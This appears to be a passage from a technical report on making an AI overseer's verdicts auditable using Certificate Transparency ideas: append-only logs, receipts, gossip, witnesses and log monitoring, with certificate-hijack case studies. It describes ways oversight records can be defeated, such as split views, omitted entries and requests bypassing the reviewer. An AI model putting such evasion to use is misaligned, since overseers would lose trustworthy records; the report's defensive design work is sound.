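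Spare logs make stopping much less painful. Suppose each log is available 99% of the time, the minimum that Chrome demanded of its logs in 2016. A tool server that depends on one log would be stuck for more than three and a half days a year. If it needs receipts from any two of three logs, and their outages are independent, the share of time it is stuck is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 2.6 hours a year. Real outages are less independent than that, because logs may share a cloud provider or a bug.

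For the remaining hours, the sensible default is probably to block irreversible actions and allow a fixed number of others. The tool server would queue the unlogged verdicts and submit them afterwards, marked as late. A person could approve an urgent exception.

### Recording what produces no verdict

The decisions that most need explaining may leave no verdict at all, as when Anthropic's contractor system ran with its classifier off.

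Exceptions that staff make are the easiest to record, because the tool server can treat them like approvals. If an engineer needs to run a command the overseer would block, the tool server accepts a signed override only if it comes with a receipt. The log entry names the engineer and gives the exception's scope, the reason for it and when it ends. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents, already requires something similar. Its receipts cover denied and deferred actions as well as permitted ones, and they identify anyone who approved the action and when they did so.

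The log needs regular entries to show when the overseer is off. The overseer could add one every minute with its current configuration and the number of verdicts since the last such entry. A missing entry would then reveal a fault within a minute, even if there had been no requests. But a server can be running and still let everything through, so a better entry would also include the result of a test request that the overseer should block, sent by the same route as ordinary traffic. The tests have to vary, or somebody could program the overseer to recognise them.

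Sequence numbers expose missing records. If the log contains verdicts 88,411 and 88,413, a reader can ask what happened to 88,412. The overseer must assign each number before it judges the request. Otherwise, it could drop an awkward case without leaving a gap.

Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, builds on the same idea. The AI system records an attempt, with a hash of the prompt, before any safety check begins. Every attempt must later have exactly one outcome, so that

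attempts = refusals + answers + errors

Each logged attempt should end in an answer, a refusal or an error. If a log shows 1,000 attempts, 960 answers, 35 refusals and 3 errors, two requests are either still in progress or missing their outcomes. Kamimura acknowledges that this check can miss deleted or unlogged requests. If someone removes both an attempt and its outcome, the totals still match, although an append-only log would expose the removal. The totals also don't include requests for which nobody logged an attempt.

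Only a count kept separately from the reviewer's can reveal requests that bypassed it. In OpenAI's figures for Codex, the reviewer approved 713 actions and denied seven, so a tool server should count 713 actions carried out outside the sandbox. If it counted 715, at least two would have run without the reviewer's approval. Equal totals aren't enough, because a denied action that ran anyway and an approved one that never ran would cancel out. The comparison has to match each action to its own approval or override.

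*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose signed log passes every cryptographic check and contains three external emails with attachments. The mail gateway shows four from the same account. The signatures authenticate the entries in the log, but they can't rule out that someone rewrote the whole chain and left one out. Finding the fourth email doesn't settle who is to blame. The server has no matching approval, and it takes another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected, to show who sent the email. In another of the paper's cases, no one can tell whether an approval existed because a storage migration destroyed the server's records for that hour.

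Such comparisons are most useful when someone other than the developer keeps the second count. An outside email provider or bank, for example, keeps records for its own reasons. If the developer runs the tool server, a single configuration error or dishonest manager could alter both counts.

### Keeping the contents private

Certificate logs can expose private information. A certificate for a server called new-product.example.com reveals the product as soon as the certificate is logged. DigiCert used to let customers keep certificates out of the logs for branding, privacy or network security reasons. It removed the option on 1 June 2026, ahead of Google's new rule, and told those customers to use private certificates instead. Apple lets the administrators of an organisation's devices relax the logging requirement for internal servers.

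Developers of the logs considered proposals to hide domain names. According to Chromium's documentation, none of them balanced the needs of website owners against the risk to users, because attackers and untrustworthy CAs could hide certificates in the same way. Chrome therefore supports no method of hiding names, and website owners who want to keep theirs secret have to leave the public system.

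That answer doesn't work for overseers, because nearly all their records are sensitive. A verdict may concern a medical question or a company's unreleased code. Kamimura's draft forbids storing the prompt and requires a hash of it instead. To make it harder to guess the prompt from its hash, the draft suggests access controls and rate limits. A random salt for each entry would be more direct and would still allow the log to be public.

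| Method | What the public can still check | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| Salted hash | The number of entries, and that nobody has changed them | The contents |
| Delayed publication | Everything, after the delay | The chance to stop harm while it is happening |
| Access for auditors only | That the log is intact, and whatever the auditors report | The chance to notice what the auditors missed |

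If the log stores salted hashes and the company gives an affected user the verdict, the salt and the receipt, the user can later prove what the overseer decided, and the company can't substitute a different reason. Salted hashes also let the company delete a record without changing the append-only log. Once it destroys the record and its salt, in practice the remaining hash reveals nothing about the person.

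Delayed publication suits policies and old settings but not conversations, which are just as private a year later. Giving access only to auditors is the least satisfying option, since two audits missed eMudhra's keys, but auditors may be the only people who can lawfully read some of the records.

*Notarized Agents* takes another approach, encrypting each receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it. The owner searches the log for a hash of the token that authorised the agent, decrypts the matching entries and reconstructs what the agent did. This gives the record to the person most likely to recognise an action they never wanted. The hash has to be readable for the search to work, so other readers can apparently tell which entries belong together and when the agent was active. Kamimura warns of the same kind of leak from timestamps and session numbers.

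A company could combine these methods by publishing a salted hash of every verdict, giving users the salts for their own cases, and letting auditors read a sample. The public would then know how many verdicts there were, but not whether any were right.

### Standards that AI logs could use

The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) began with records about software. Its architecture became a standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. An issuer registers a signed statement with a log, which the standard calls a transparency service, and gets back a receipt that can be sent with the statement. A companion standard defines the format of the receipts. Another, published in July, lets the issuer sign a hash of a document and keep the document elsewhere, which an overseer would need to do for confidential records.

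SCITT doesn't specify what an AI record should contain. Several individuals have written drafts to fill that gap, including Kamimura's on refusals and a companion on refused agent actions. Slides from the IETF's July 2026 meeting describe tests of an "agent action capsule", a signed record of what an agent did. In one test, two independent services registered the same signed statement, and both receipts passed verification. All seven parties in the wider exercise ran into the problem of turning a record into bytes. Two programs can write the same fields in a different order and get different hashes. One party found "the hard way" that it had to hash the bytes of an identifier rather than its written form. Such a mismatch would cause a tool server that compares hashes before acting to refuse legitimate actions.

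Another presentation at the meeting covered a record that passes every log check even though the attestation of the machine that produced it fails, because the evidence isn't fresh. The presenter's rule was to keep the record but reject the claim that a trustworthy machine produced it. An overseer's tool server would need the same rule, since an old attestation doesn't show how a machine is configured today.

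The group may not take this work further. Its main documents are finished, and the chairs offered a choice between winding down, adopting a new charter, and keeping a registry of uses that other groups develop. The drafts on agents and refusals are still individual proposals that the IETF has not endorsed.

### What the law requires, and what exists

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically, and it requires companies to keep the records for at least six months. It doesn't require companies to publish the records or use an append-only log, and many overseers of chatbots and coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk category.

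The Act originally set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to as late as December 2027 for most of these systems. A presenter at the IETF's July meeting still described the duty as nine days away, but given the proposal, the slide is poor evidence of the date that applies. Another draft submitted to the IETF applies SCITT to a different part of the Act, Article 50, which covers telling people when they are dealing with AI or its products. The draft's reference implementation anchors the log in the Bitcoin blockchain.

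Kamimura wrote the refusal draft partly in response to an incident in January 2026, when, by Kamimura's account, Grok produced millions of harmful images while its provider said that moderation was working. Outsiders could not check that claim, and they would still have trouble doing so with the draft's help, since a provider could bypass the logging. The organisation behind the draft has published a proof of concept, but nobody has assessed it against the draft's requirements. As of October 2026, Kamimura knew of no implementation by anyone else. The agent action capsule has a working public log, which records test statements from its developers and their partners. Neither project involves an AI company publishing the verdicts of an overseer that it relies on.

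## Making sure everyone is shown the same log

The operator of an append-only log can deceive people even when the log passes every check, by keeping two copies and showing them to different people. This is called a split view. For example, the operator could duplicate a log, add a false certificate for a bank to only one copy, and keep adding new entries to both. The people the attacker wants to spy on would get their tree heads and proofs from the copy with the false certificate, and the bank would get its own from the other copy.

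If the victim's software requests an inclusion proof, the proof passes because the false certificate is in the copy the victim sees. A consistency proof against last week's tree head also passes, since both copies contain everything from before the split. The bank's checks pass for the same reasons. A consistency proof only compares a log with what the same reader saw earlier, so it can't reveal what other readers saw. The operator must keep track of which reader gets which copy, because a tree head from the wrong copy would not be consistent with the one the reader saved.

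The omission attack takes less work. The operator signs a receipt for the false certificate but never adds the certificate to the log. Everyone then sees the same log, and every consistency proof passes.

### Comparing tree heads

Readers can expose a split view by gossip, which means comparing the tree heads they were shown. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) presents two ways to do this over ordinary web traffic. In the simpler one, a browser attaches the largest tree head it has seen to its request for a page, and the website replies with its own. Two signed tree heads with the same number of entries but different root hashes are proof of dishonesty that anyone can check. If the entry counts differ, both sides ask the log for a consistency proof, which an operator with two copies can't supply. Failure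 to supply the proof is weaker evidence, because the log might just be down, so everyone who receives a warning about it has to test the log independently.

The other version sends two tree heads together with the consistency proof that connects them, so the recipient doesn't have to request the proof from the log. Chuat and colleagues simulated a year of browsing in 112 countries, with one internet user in 1,000 taking part. The simpler version added requests to the log equal to 8.58% of the participants' encrypted connections. Including the proofs reduced this to 0.0058%.

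A single victim would expose the attack by later connecting to one honest website that gossips. If a government deceived its whole country, a traveller's phone could carry the evidence across the border. Both cases depend on the victim's device eventually connecting to something the attacker doesn't control.

### The IETF's three kinds of gossip

Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018), in *Gossiping in CT*, a draft standard, proposed three mechanisms to be used together.

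| Mechanism | What the browser sends | Cost in privacy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCT feedback | A site's receipts and certificates, back to the same site on a later visit; the site forwards them to organisations that check logs | Very little, since the site already knows about the visit | Sites have to install it |
| STH pollination | Tree heads, to any participating site, which offers others in return | Small if many people hold the same tree head | To protect itself, a browser must also fetch proofs without revealing which sites it visited |
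| Trusted auditor | Receipts, certificates and tree heads, to an organisation the user has chosen | The organisation learns the user's browsing history | Few people would agree to it |

A log operator could give one person a unique tree head and recognise that person by it later. The draft therefore told browsers to ignore any log that signs more than one tree head an hour, and any tree head more than 14 days old. That leaves at most 14 × 24 = 336 usable tree heads per log at any time. An operator could still sort people into 336 groups, and two operators working together could sort them into 336², or 112,896.

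Some real logs issue tree heads more often than that. *SoK* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022) reports querying the logs once a second in November 2021 and getting a new tree head every time from some of Google's. Browsers following the draft would have had to ignore those logs.

Websites were the other obstacle to gossip. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a survey in which at most 0.015% of domains offered the pages it needed. Browsers also had no good way to fetch proofs without revealing which sites their users visited. A browser could have avoided asking the log by storing a hash of every certificate, but that would have taken 185.6 gigabytes in 2022.

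Google tried to route the requests through DNS resolvers, the servers that look up website addresses and so already receive the names of sites a user might visit. But browsers look up many addresses that the user never visits, so a request for a proof would reveal to the resolver which sites the user had opened. A delayed request might also go through a different resolver if the user had changed networks.

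Nordberg and colleagues submitted the draft for publication as an experimental standard in March 2017, and the IETF asked for revisions that October. They posted their last version in January 2018. It has since expired, and the IETF's steering group lists it as "Dead".

### The odds of catching a split view

Even with wide adoption, gossip would work much better against mass deception than against an attack on one person. If a share q of all readers sees the false copy, and m readers chosen at random compare tree heads, the chance that at least one of them has the false copy is

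1 − (1 − q)^m

If one reader in 10,000 is deceived and 10,000 readers compare the logs they were shown, the chance that the group includes a deceived reader is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. With 30,000 readers it rises to 95%. But if the attacker deceives a single person out of a billion, a group of 10,000 has about a one in 100,000 chance of including the victim.

The formula also assumes that at least one reader in the group has the honest copy. If all m readers have the false one, which happens with probability q^m, their copies will match and they will notice nothing. On the web this is unlikely enough to ignore, but it is a much bigger problem when all the readers belong to one company.

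### Chrome's random checks on receipts

Instead of using gossip, some copies of Chrome have, since March 2021, sent Google a sample of the receipts they receive, and Google checks whether the logs contain the certificates those receipts were issued for. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) describes the original design, which covered only users who had already agreed to share extra security data with Google. *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) announced a plan to include everyone who had not turned off Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous websites.

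Joe DeBlasio described the resulting arrangement in a 2023 reply to Wang (2022), in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*:

- With Safe Browsing off, Chrome audits nothing.
- With enhanced protection, Chrome picks a small share of connections and sends Google the certificate, its receipts and the website's name.
- With standard protection, Chrome picks a small share of connections and looks up one receipt in a way that partly hides which one it is. It sends the certificate, receipts and website's name only if Google should know the receipt but doesn't.

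In the partly hidden lookup, Chrome hashes the log entry promised in the receipt and sends Google the beginning of the hash. Google returns the endings of every hash it knows that starts the same way, and Chrome checks whether its own is among them. Google learns that the user visited one of a group of sites, but not which one.

The plan shortened each hash to 12 bytes (96 bits), which is enough to prevent accidental matches. Tom Ritter pointed out that an attacker could still keep producing variants of a false entry until one had the same shortened hash as a genuine entry. With about 2³² genuine hashes to match, this would take roughly 2⁹⁶ ÷ 2³² = 2⁶⁴ attempts, which is a lot of computation but perhaps not beyond a government. DeBlasio replied that the final hashes would probably be longer.

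Lehmkuhl (2024) got further details from Chrome's engineers in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*. Chrome samples one receipt in 10,000, and a browser with standard protection can never send more than three full reports. Most users therefore take part rarely or never. The checks have still caught receipts for certificates that were missing from their logs, most recently when Sectigo's Sabre log fell behind in 2024.

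Lehmkuhl, then a doctoral student at MIT, also found that the lookup hides less than Chrome's engineers had thought. Over 95% of page loads go to the million most popular sites, so most of the group that shares a hash beginning can be ruled out as unlikely, typically leaving about two plausible sites. DeBlasio accepted the criticism but considered the loss of privacy small because the lookups are rare and carry no login details.

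DeBlasio also said that the system isn't effective against a targeted attack. A single victim's browser would have a one in 10,000 chance of auditing the false receipt. An audit is much more likely in a mass attack. DigiNotar's false Google certificate reached about 300,000 internet addresses. If a tenth of those had been participating browsers, the chance of at least one audit would have been 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or about 95%.

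That figure assumes the report gets through. Stark and Thompson warn that an attacker who controls the network could block reports, or study users' traffic beforehand and avoid attacking those who take part. Thompson (2020), in *Retrying and persisting SCT audit reports*, proposed storing failed reports and resending them later, so the attacker would have to control the victim's connection for longer.

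Auditing also made Google's own logs less essential. Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*, links the end of that requirement to the start of auditing, which offers some protection whichever logs a CA uses.

### Who can be blamed

Detecting that something is wrong is easier than establishing who did it. Treitz and Robert Künnemann tested whether certificate logs, gossip and receipt auditing meet the standard of accountability described earlier, which requires identifying every guilty party and no innocent one. They modeled each system as a set of rules for Tamarin, a program that either finds an attack on a protocol or proves that none exists within the model.

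In their model, the attacker controls the network and can take over CAs, logs and log watchers, but can't forge signatures or break hash functions. A dishonest operator can keep any number of logs instead of the one an honest operator keeps. The model assumes that domain owners have told log watchers which certificates are genuine, and that the connection to each log is secure. Without a secure connection, an attacker could replay a response that an honest log sent before adding an entry, and make it look as if the log had omitted that entry.

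| System | Whom the public must trust for a false certificate to be traced to the guilty CA | Can a trusted log watcher identify a dishonest log? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate logs alone | The log watcher and the logs | No |
| Logs with gossip | The log watcher and the logs | Yes |
| Logs with receipt auditing | The log watcher | Yes |

With certificate logs alone, a corrupt CA can sign a false certificate and a corrupt log can hide it from the log watcher, so the log watcher blames no one. Auditing removes the need for an honest log because the browser sends the log watcher the certificate, with the CA's signature as evidence.

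Gossip gives the log watcher only a tree head. That is enough to show that the log's operator has presented inconsistent versions of it, but nobody can recover a certificate from a root hash, so the watcher can't tell whether the hidden certificate was false or which CA signed it. A dishonest operator could even create an inconsistency deliberately over a good certificate, and an innocent CA would come under suspicion.

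These results hold only for certificates that a browser audits, so in Chrome they cover very few connections. They also depend on a trustworthy log watcher, which for Chrome is Google. A log watcher could receive a false certificate and do nothing, and outsiders couldn't tell that it had ever received it.

To close this gap, Treitz has the log watcher return a signed acknowledgement of every certificate a browser submits. If a bank later finds a false certificate in use, obtains the acknowledgement for it and knows that the log watcher never raised an alarm, the bank can prove that the log watcher ignored the certificate. In the model, this makes it possible to hold CAs, logs and log watchers to account even if all three are corrupt.

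Treitz presents this as a possible mechanism, not a finished design. A browser that holds the acknowledgement may have trouble getting it to the bank, because identifying the bank's real server is the problem that certificates are supposed to solve. More realistically, the bank could occasionally pose as an ordinary browser to test the log watcher it has hired.

### Witnesses check before anyone relies on the log

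Gossip and auditing both detect deception after it has happened, and both fail if the attacker can stop the victim's device from reporting it. In 2016, Ewa Syta and colleagues proposed collective signing to avoid this problem. Before a client accepts a statement from an authority such as a log, a large group of independent witnesses must see and sign it. Their prototype combined the signatures of more than 8,000 witnesses into one short signature in under two seconds. The signature is sent with the statement, so a victim can check it without contacting anyone else, even if the attacker controls the whole connection.

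Today's witnesses usually work in smaller groups and sign separately. A log gets a tree head witnessed as follows:

1. The log's operator signs a new tree head and sends it to each witness, with a consistency proof from the last tree head that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof against its saved copy of that earlier tree head.
3. If the proof passes, the witness saves the new tree head and signs it, with the time.
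4. The operator publishes the tree head with the witnesses' signatures, and readers reject it if there are too few.

An honest witness can't sign tree heads from both copies of a split log, because neither extends the other. Anyone relying on a witness's signature also needs to check its time, because the operator could otherwise hide recent entries from them by showing an old tree head that the witnesses had properly signed.

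Witnessing takes little work, since a witness stores only one tree head per log. Transparency.dev notes that a witness treats every log as a generic data structure, whereas anyone checking the entries has to understand what they mean. One witness can therefore serve logs of certificates, software and AI decisions. Sigsum, a log for software signatures, already relies on witnesses. In 2025, developers of several logs began organising a shared public network of witnesses so that a new log wouldn't have to recruit its own.

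### How many witnesses would have to cheat

Suppose there are n witnesses and readers require signatures from k of them. To maintain a split view, an operator needs k signatures on each copy's tree head, or 2k in total. With only n witnesses, at least 2k − n of them must have signed both. Any witness that signed both is dishonest or has lost control of its key.

With ten witnesses and seven required signatures, that is 2 × 7 − 10 = 4. Requiring more signatures makes cheating harder, but fewer witnesses can then be offline before the log has to stop:

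| Signatures required out of 10 | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

With five required, the operator could send one copy to five witnesses and the other copy to the remaining five, and the attack would work even though every witness was honest.

The calculation also assumes that all readers use the same list of witnesses. If two readers each trust ten witnesses and have none in common, an operator could show each group a different copy without corrupting any of them. Four witnesses with the same owner are effectively one witness, however many keys they have.

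### Certificates that exist only in a log

Browsers don't currently require witnesses for certificate logs, but Merkle Tree Certificates, an IETF proposal to put inclusion proofs into certificates, would add something similar. Each CA keeps its own log and signs tree heads instead of individual certificates. Other organisations confirm that the log has only grown and add their signatures, and the browser decides which signatures to require. A certificate consists of a log entry and its inclusion proof, so a CA can't issue one and leave it out of the log.

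In 2022, Meiklejohn and colleagues ruled out putting inclusion proofs in certificates. Logs could take up to 24 hours to add an entry, while web-hosting companies promised certificates within minutes or hours. A proof also refers to a particular tree head, and in some low-volume logs successive tree heads typically differed by fewer than two certificates. A browser that asked a log about such a tree head would practically have revealed to the log which website its user was visiting.

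Merkle Tree Certificates avoid the delay because the CA adds the entry to its own log as part of issuing the certificate. They reduce the privacy problem by having browsers download occasional tree heads, called landmarks, in advance. Everyone gets the same landmarks, and each covers a very large number of certificates. A website whose certificate is too new for the latest landmark can use a larger version that includes the signatures.

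Browser makers also want this design because it saves space. Signatures that can withstand quantum computers are big. One common type takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical signature today. A certificate covered by a landmark needs no signature from the CA, and if the landmark covers 8 million certificates, the inclusion proof has 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. Google and Cloudflare began testing the design in late 2025, and in early 2026 Google outlined plans for wider use in 2027.

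### When one company runs everything

A certificate log's readers belong to many unconnected organisations, but an AI company may run the overseer, the log and every tool server that relies on them. If those servers compared tree heads, the tree heads would always match, because every server would get the same copy of the log. The company could publish a different copy that leaves out some embarrassing approvals, and no outsider would have a tree head from the internal log to compare it with.

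Business customers that run their own tool servers could help detect a split view, in which different readers are given different copies of the log. A bank that accepts payment orders from AI agents, for example, would hold tree heads from the copy its approvals came from. Comparing them with the tree heads held by a university that reads the public log would reveal any split view between the two.

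Such a bank could also audit receipts far more thoroughly than Chrome does. Chrome checks only a small sample because a receipt identifies a website. The salted hash of a verdict reveals nothing about what the verdict says, so the bank could send every receipt to an outside body. Even a 1% sample would have a 95% chance of exposing a company that had left 300 of the bank's approvals out of its public log.

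Treitz's results suggest a limit to this, however. An outside body that receives only hashes is much like a log watcher that receives gossip. It could prove that the log had omitted an approval, but not that the overseer had been wrong to give it. To blame the overseer, it would need the signed verdict, the salt, and enough of the evidence to judge whether the decision followed the policy. Sharing more would improve accountability but reduce privacy, so the bank would have to decide how much to hand over.

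### Who could witness an overseer's log

Witnesses are the best fit for a company that runs everything itself, because they don't need access to its systems or its users' data. The difficulty is finding witnesses that are independent enough.

| Possible witness | Reason to refuse a second copy | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Hidden approvals could harm them | They depend on the company's service |
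| Rival AI developers | They would gain from exposing the company | They could withhold signatures to disrupt its service |
| Government AI institutes | Oversight is their job | Their government may want some decisions kept secret |
| Universities and non-profit log operators | Their reputation depends on it | The company may fund them |

A mixture of witnesses would be safer than any one group. If there are ten witnesses and seven must sign, the company should choose them so that no four have the same owner, main funder or government. This would also prevent a hostile rival from stopping the log, because the log can continue if any three witnesses refuse to sign.

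Consistency proofs would add little traffic. If the log recorded a billion verdicts a day, a proof after a year would contain at most 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. At one tree head a minute, each witness would receive about 1.8 megabytes of proofs a day.

Waiting for distant witnesses could slow down a log that signs tree heads many times a second. For easily reversed actions, a tool server could rely on the log's own tree head and check a minute later that the next witnessed tree head extends it. If it doesn't, the tool server has evidence of a split view, and the harm has lasted at most a minute or so.

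A tool server that waits for an inclusion proof under a witnessed tree head is protected against both attacks. The approval can't be missing from the log, and no one can show outsiders a version that omits it unless at least four witnesses cheat. But a company that owns the tool server can still turn the check off, and the witnesses would see nothing unusual.

Witnesses would also miss anything that never reached the log, such as requests that bypassed the overseer. They couldn't be sure that the entries behind a root hash still existed, because they can check a consistency proof without seeing the entries. Making sure of that requires another organisation to keep a full copy of the log.

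## Finding wrongful decisions in the record

Witnesses can confirm that a log is intact without reading its entries, but only someone who knows the facts can notice that an entry is false. For certificates, that is the domain owner, who knows which ones it requested. Google, for example, would have known immediately that it had never ordered DigiNotar's false certificate. Treitz calls this access to the ground truth. The CA doesn't have it, because it can't tell a successful impostor from any other customer, and neither does the log.

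### From a log entry to a revocation

Few owners read the logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, calculated that even the smallest useful set of logs was growing by about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day in 2018. Most owners therefore rely on a log watcher. If an impostor obtained a certificate for a bank's domain, the alert would go through these steps:

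1. The CA submits the precertificate to the logs.
2. The log watcher downloads the new entries, extracts the domain names and finds the bank's among them.
3. The log watcher emails the bank, naming the CA and the certificate.
4. The bank looks for a matching order and finds none.
5. The bank reports the certificate to the CA, which revokes it, and to the browser makers, which can add it to their blocklists.

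The fourth step becomes a burden when nearly every alert is routine. Cloudflare watches the logs for more than 650,000 customer domains and also orders certificates for many of them. Some of these certificates renew up to six times a year, and every renewal used to trigger an alert. *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* (Yang and Nakarikanti) quotes a customer who had turned the alerts off: "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end." Renewals will become more frequent, because the industry has voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate to 47 days by 2029.

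Cloudflare now checks each log entry against the certificates it ordered itself before sending an alert. When it creates a key pair for a certificate, it stores a hash of the public key. The same key appears in the precertificate and the final certificate, so the alerting system can hash the key in a new log entry and look it up. If it finds a match, it sends no alert. This is safe because only Cloudflare has the private key, so nobody else could use the certificate. Customers who upload certificates from elsewhere still get alerts about them.

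Cloudflare had first considered matching on a fingerprint of the certificate's contents. But the ordering system never receives the precertificate, so it could record the fingerprint only after the final certificate arrived, when the alert would already have gone out. A company that wanted to match an overseer's verdicts against users' requests would likewise need an identifier recorded before the verdict exists.

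### Certificates from hijacked country domains

In late September 2026, attackers compromised the domains of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as). They changed the official records that tell computers where to find the websites under those endings. A CA uses the same records to check whether an applicant controls a domain, so the attackers could pass the check for domains they didn't own. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) says the company has no reason to believe the CAs did anything wrong.

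Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains* reconstructed Google's part of the attack from the public logs:

| Names on the certificates | Issued | Revoked |
|---|---|---|
| google.com.gh, youtube.com.gh | 22 September | 26 September |
| google.sl, google.com.sl, youtube.sl | 25 September | 1 October |
| google.as, youtube.as | 27 September | 1 October |

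Let's Encrypt issued all of these. A second CA service, ZeroSSL, issued another certificate for google.com.sl and revoked it on 26 September. The Australian news site iTnews compared the logs with Chrome's blocklist and counted 32 false certificates, most of them issued within about 90 minutes in each attack. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* notes that nobody has independently reproduced that count.

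The first revocations came before the week when Google says it learned of the hijacks, so someone had apparently noticed the Ghanaian certificates earlier. The attackers still obtained certificates under .as the next day.

Google blocked the certificates for its own domains and then searched the logs for other victims. *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google found several leading global brands and widely used online services, blocked their certificates too and contacted the owners where it could. Google gave no names or numbers and warned that it might have missed some domains. The warning makes sense because Google knows which certificates it ordered itself, but can only infer from circumstances, such as the domain's ending and the time of issue, that another company didn't order one.

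Google advised domain owners to watch the logs for all their domains, including ones they don't use. It also recommended restrictive CAA records, which list the CAs allowed to issue certificates for a domain. These records don't help during a hijack, because the attacker controls them. Restoring them afterwards stops the attacker from getting more certificates by using a CA's stored result of an earlier check.

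Something similar happened to Togo's domain, .tg, in 2017. Let's Encrypt revoked 38 certificates and suspended issuing new ones, as its staff explained in the forum thread *Error creating new authz :: Policy forbids issuing for name*. Cater (2017) spotted the certificates, including one for google.tg, in Mozilla's blocklist three days after they were issued (*tg Certificates Issued by Let's Encrypt*).

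An inspector checking the CAs' procedures would have found nothing wrong in the 2026 case. An AI overseer can fail the same way if an attacker falsifies its evidence. Its approval would follow from that evidence and its policy, so only someone who knew the real facts could tell that the approval was wrong.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public DNS resolver at the internet address 1.1.1.1. Certificates can cover addresses as well as domain names, and between February 2024 and August 2025 the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. They were in the public logs, but the first public report was a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued.

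According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), staff misjudged two reports that arrived through the company's bug-reporting programme. On 3 September they responded to a third, sent to a public mailing list. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) names the sender as Youfu Zhang. Cloudflare notified Fina and Microsoft within about an hour and a half of that message. Microsoft was blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning. Fina had revoked the other nine earlier, some within minutes of issuing them.

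Fina said it had been testing its system and entered the wrong address. The certificates support this, since the one Cloudflare reproduced names a fictitious company called TEST D.D. and most of the domains listed alongside 1.1.1.1 were unregistered. No one can prove control of an unregistered domain, so in this case a reader could have seen that something was wrong without knowing which certificates Cloudflare had ordered.

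Cloudflare runs certificate logs and a service that monitors them, so it could have found the certificates itself. "We failed three times," it wrote. Its alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses. It hadn't built enough filtering to separate suspicious certificates from its enormous number of routine ones, and its staff couldn't keep up with reviewing them by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't turned them on for all its domains.

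The discovery also depended on luck. Windows trusted Fina, but Chrome, Firefox and the default settings of Apple and Android devices did not. Most programs that look up addresses over an encrypted connection don't require proof of logging, so the certificates would have worked just as well there if Fina had never logged them. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them, though it acknowledged that it can't reliably detect interception close to the user.

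In a more harmful case, law enforcement, allegedly in Germany, obtained a certificate for the chat service jabber.ru and used it to intercept messages. Ristic, whose company sells log monitoring, points out that the certificate was in the logs but nobody was looking. He argues that logs still deter some attackers, who can't tell whether a domain's owner is checking.

### How much log watchers miss

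Paying a log watcher helps only if it finds the certificates. In October 2018, Li and colleagues asked five services for all valid certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites. They had no complete list, so they compared each service's answer with everything the five had found between them. The best service missed 12.6% of those certificates and the worst, Google's, missed 52.3%. In a January 2019 test of 5,000 less popular sites, the services missed between 0.1% and 22.2%, depending on the service and the popularity of the sites.

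These results are disputed. Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked on a mailing list what could be done about them. Andrew Ayer of Cert Spotter replied that the researchers had misused his service by reading only the first page of results that ran to several pages, and by counting certificates that browsers wouldn't accept anyway. He wrote that they couldn't name one certificate meeting the browsers' logging rules that Cert Spotter had missed. In particular, the study's figure of 47.1% for Cert Spotter's share of missing certificates deserves little weight.

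Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, followed six services for 52 days in early 2020. Every service failed at some point to return some of the roughly 964,000 certificates, with the share ranging from 8.4% to 65.7% depending on the service. Much of this was delay, since the services took two to 34 days to show nearly all the new certificates they eventually found. Cert Spotter and crt.sh, a free search service run by Sectigo, returned every certificate at least once. Facebook's service never returned about 40% of them.

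Comparing the services' answers exposed 14 faults. Entrust's service, for example, treated capital and small letters as different, so an attacker could have hidden a certificate from it by applying for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", which browsers treat as the same name as "www.facebook.com".

Some of these services have since closed or changed, but delays remain a problem. Stradling (2025), in *Problems monitoring Yeti2025*, reported that crt.sh was about 90 million entries behind on a single log because the log limited crt.sh's downloads. Cert Spotter had no backlog on the same log. In *Crt.sh not updating*, a forum thread from May 2026, users complained that crt.sh was about three weeks behind. The hijackers of .gh, .sl and .as obtained their certificates in under a week, so an owner who relied only on a service running three weeks behind would have learned of the attack after it was over.

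### Why a verdict is harder to check

A certificate authority certifies that a key belongs to a name, and one party knows whether that is true. When an overseer approves an action, it judges that the action is within its policy and is what the user wants. Two careful people with all the evidence may disagree about that judgement, for instance about whether "clean up the PR" gives an agent permission to overwrite a project's history.

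The user who wrote that instruction is the closest equivalent to a domain owner. But people use an overseer so that they don't have to read every command. A list of 200 approvals at the end of each session would probably get little attention, like Cloudflare's renewal emails.

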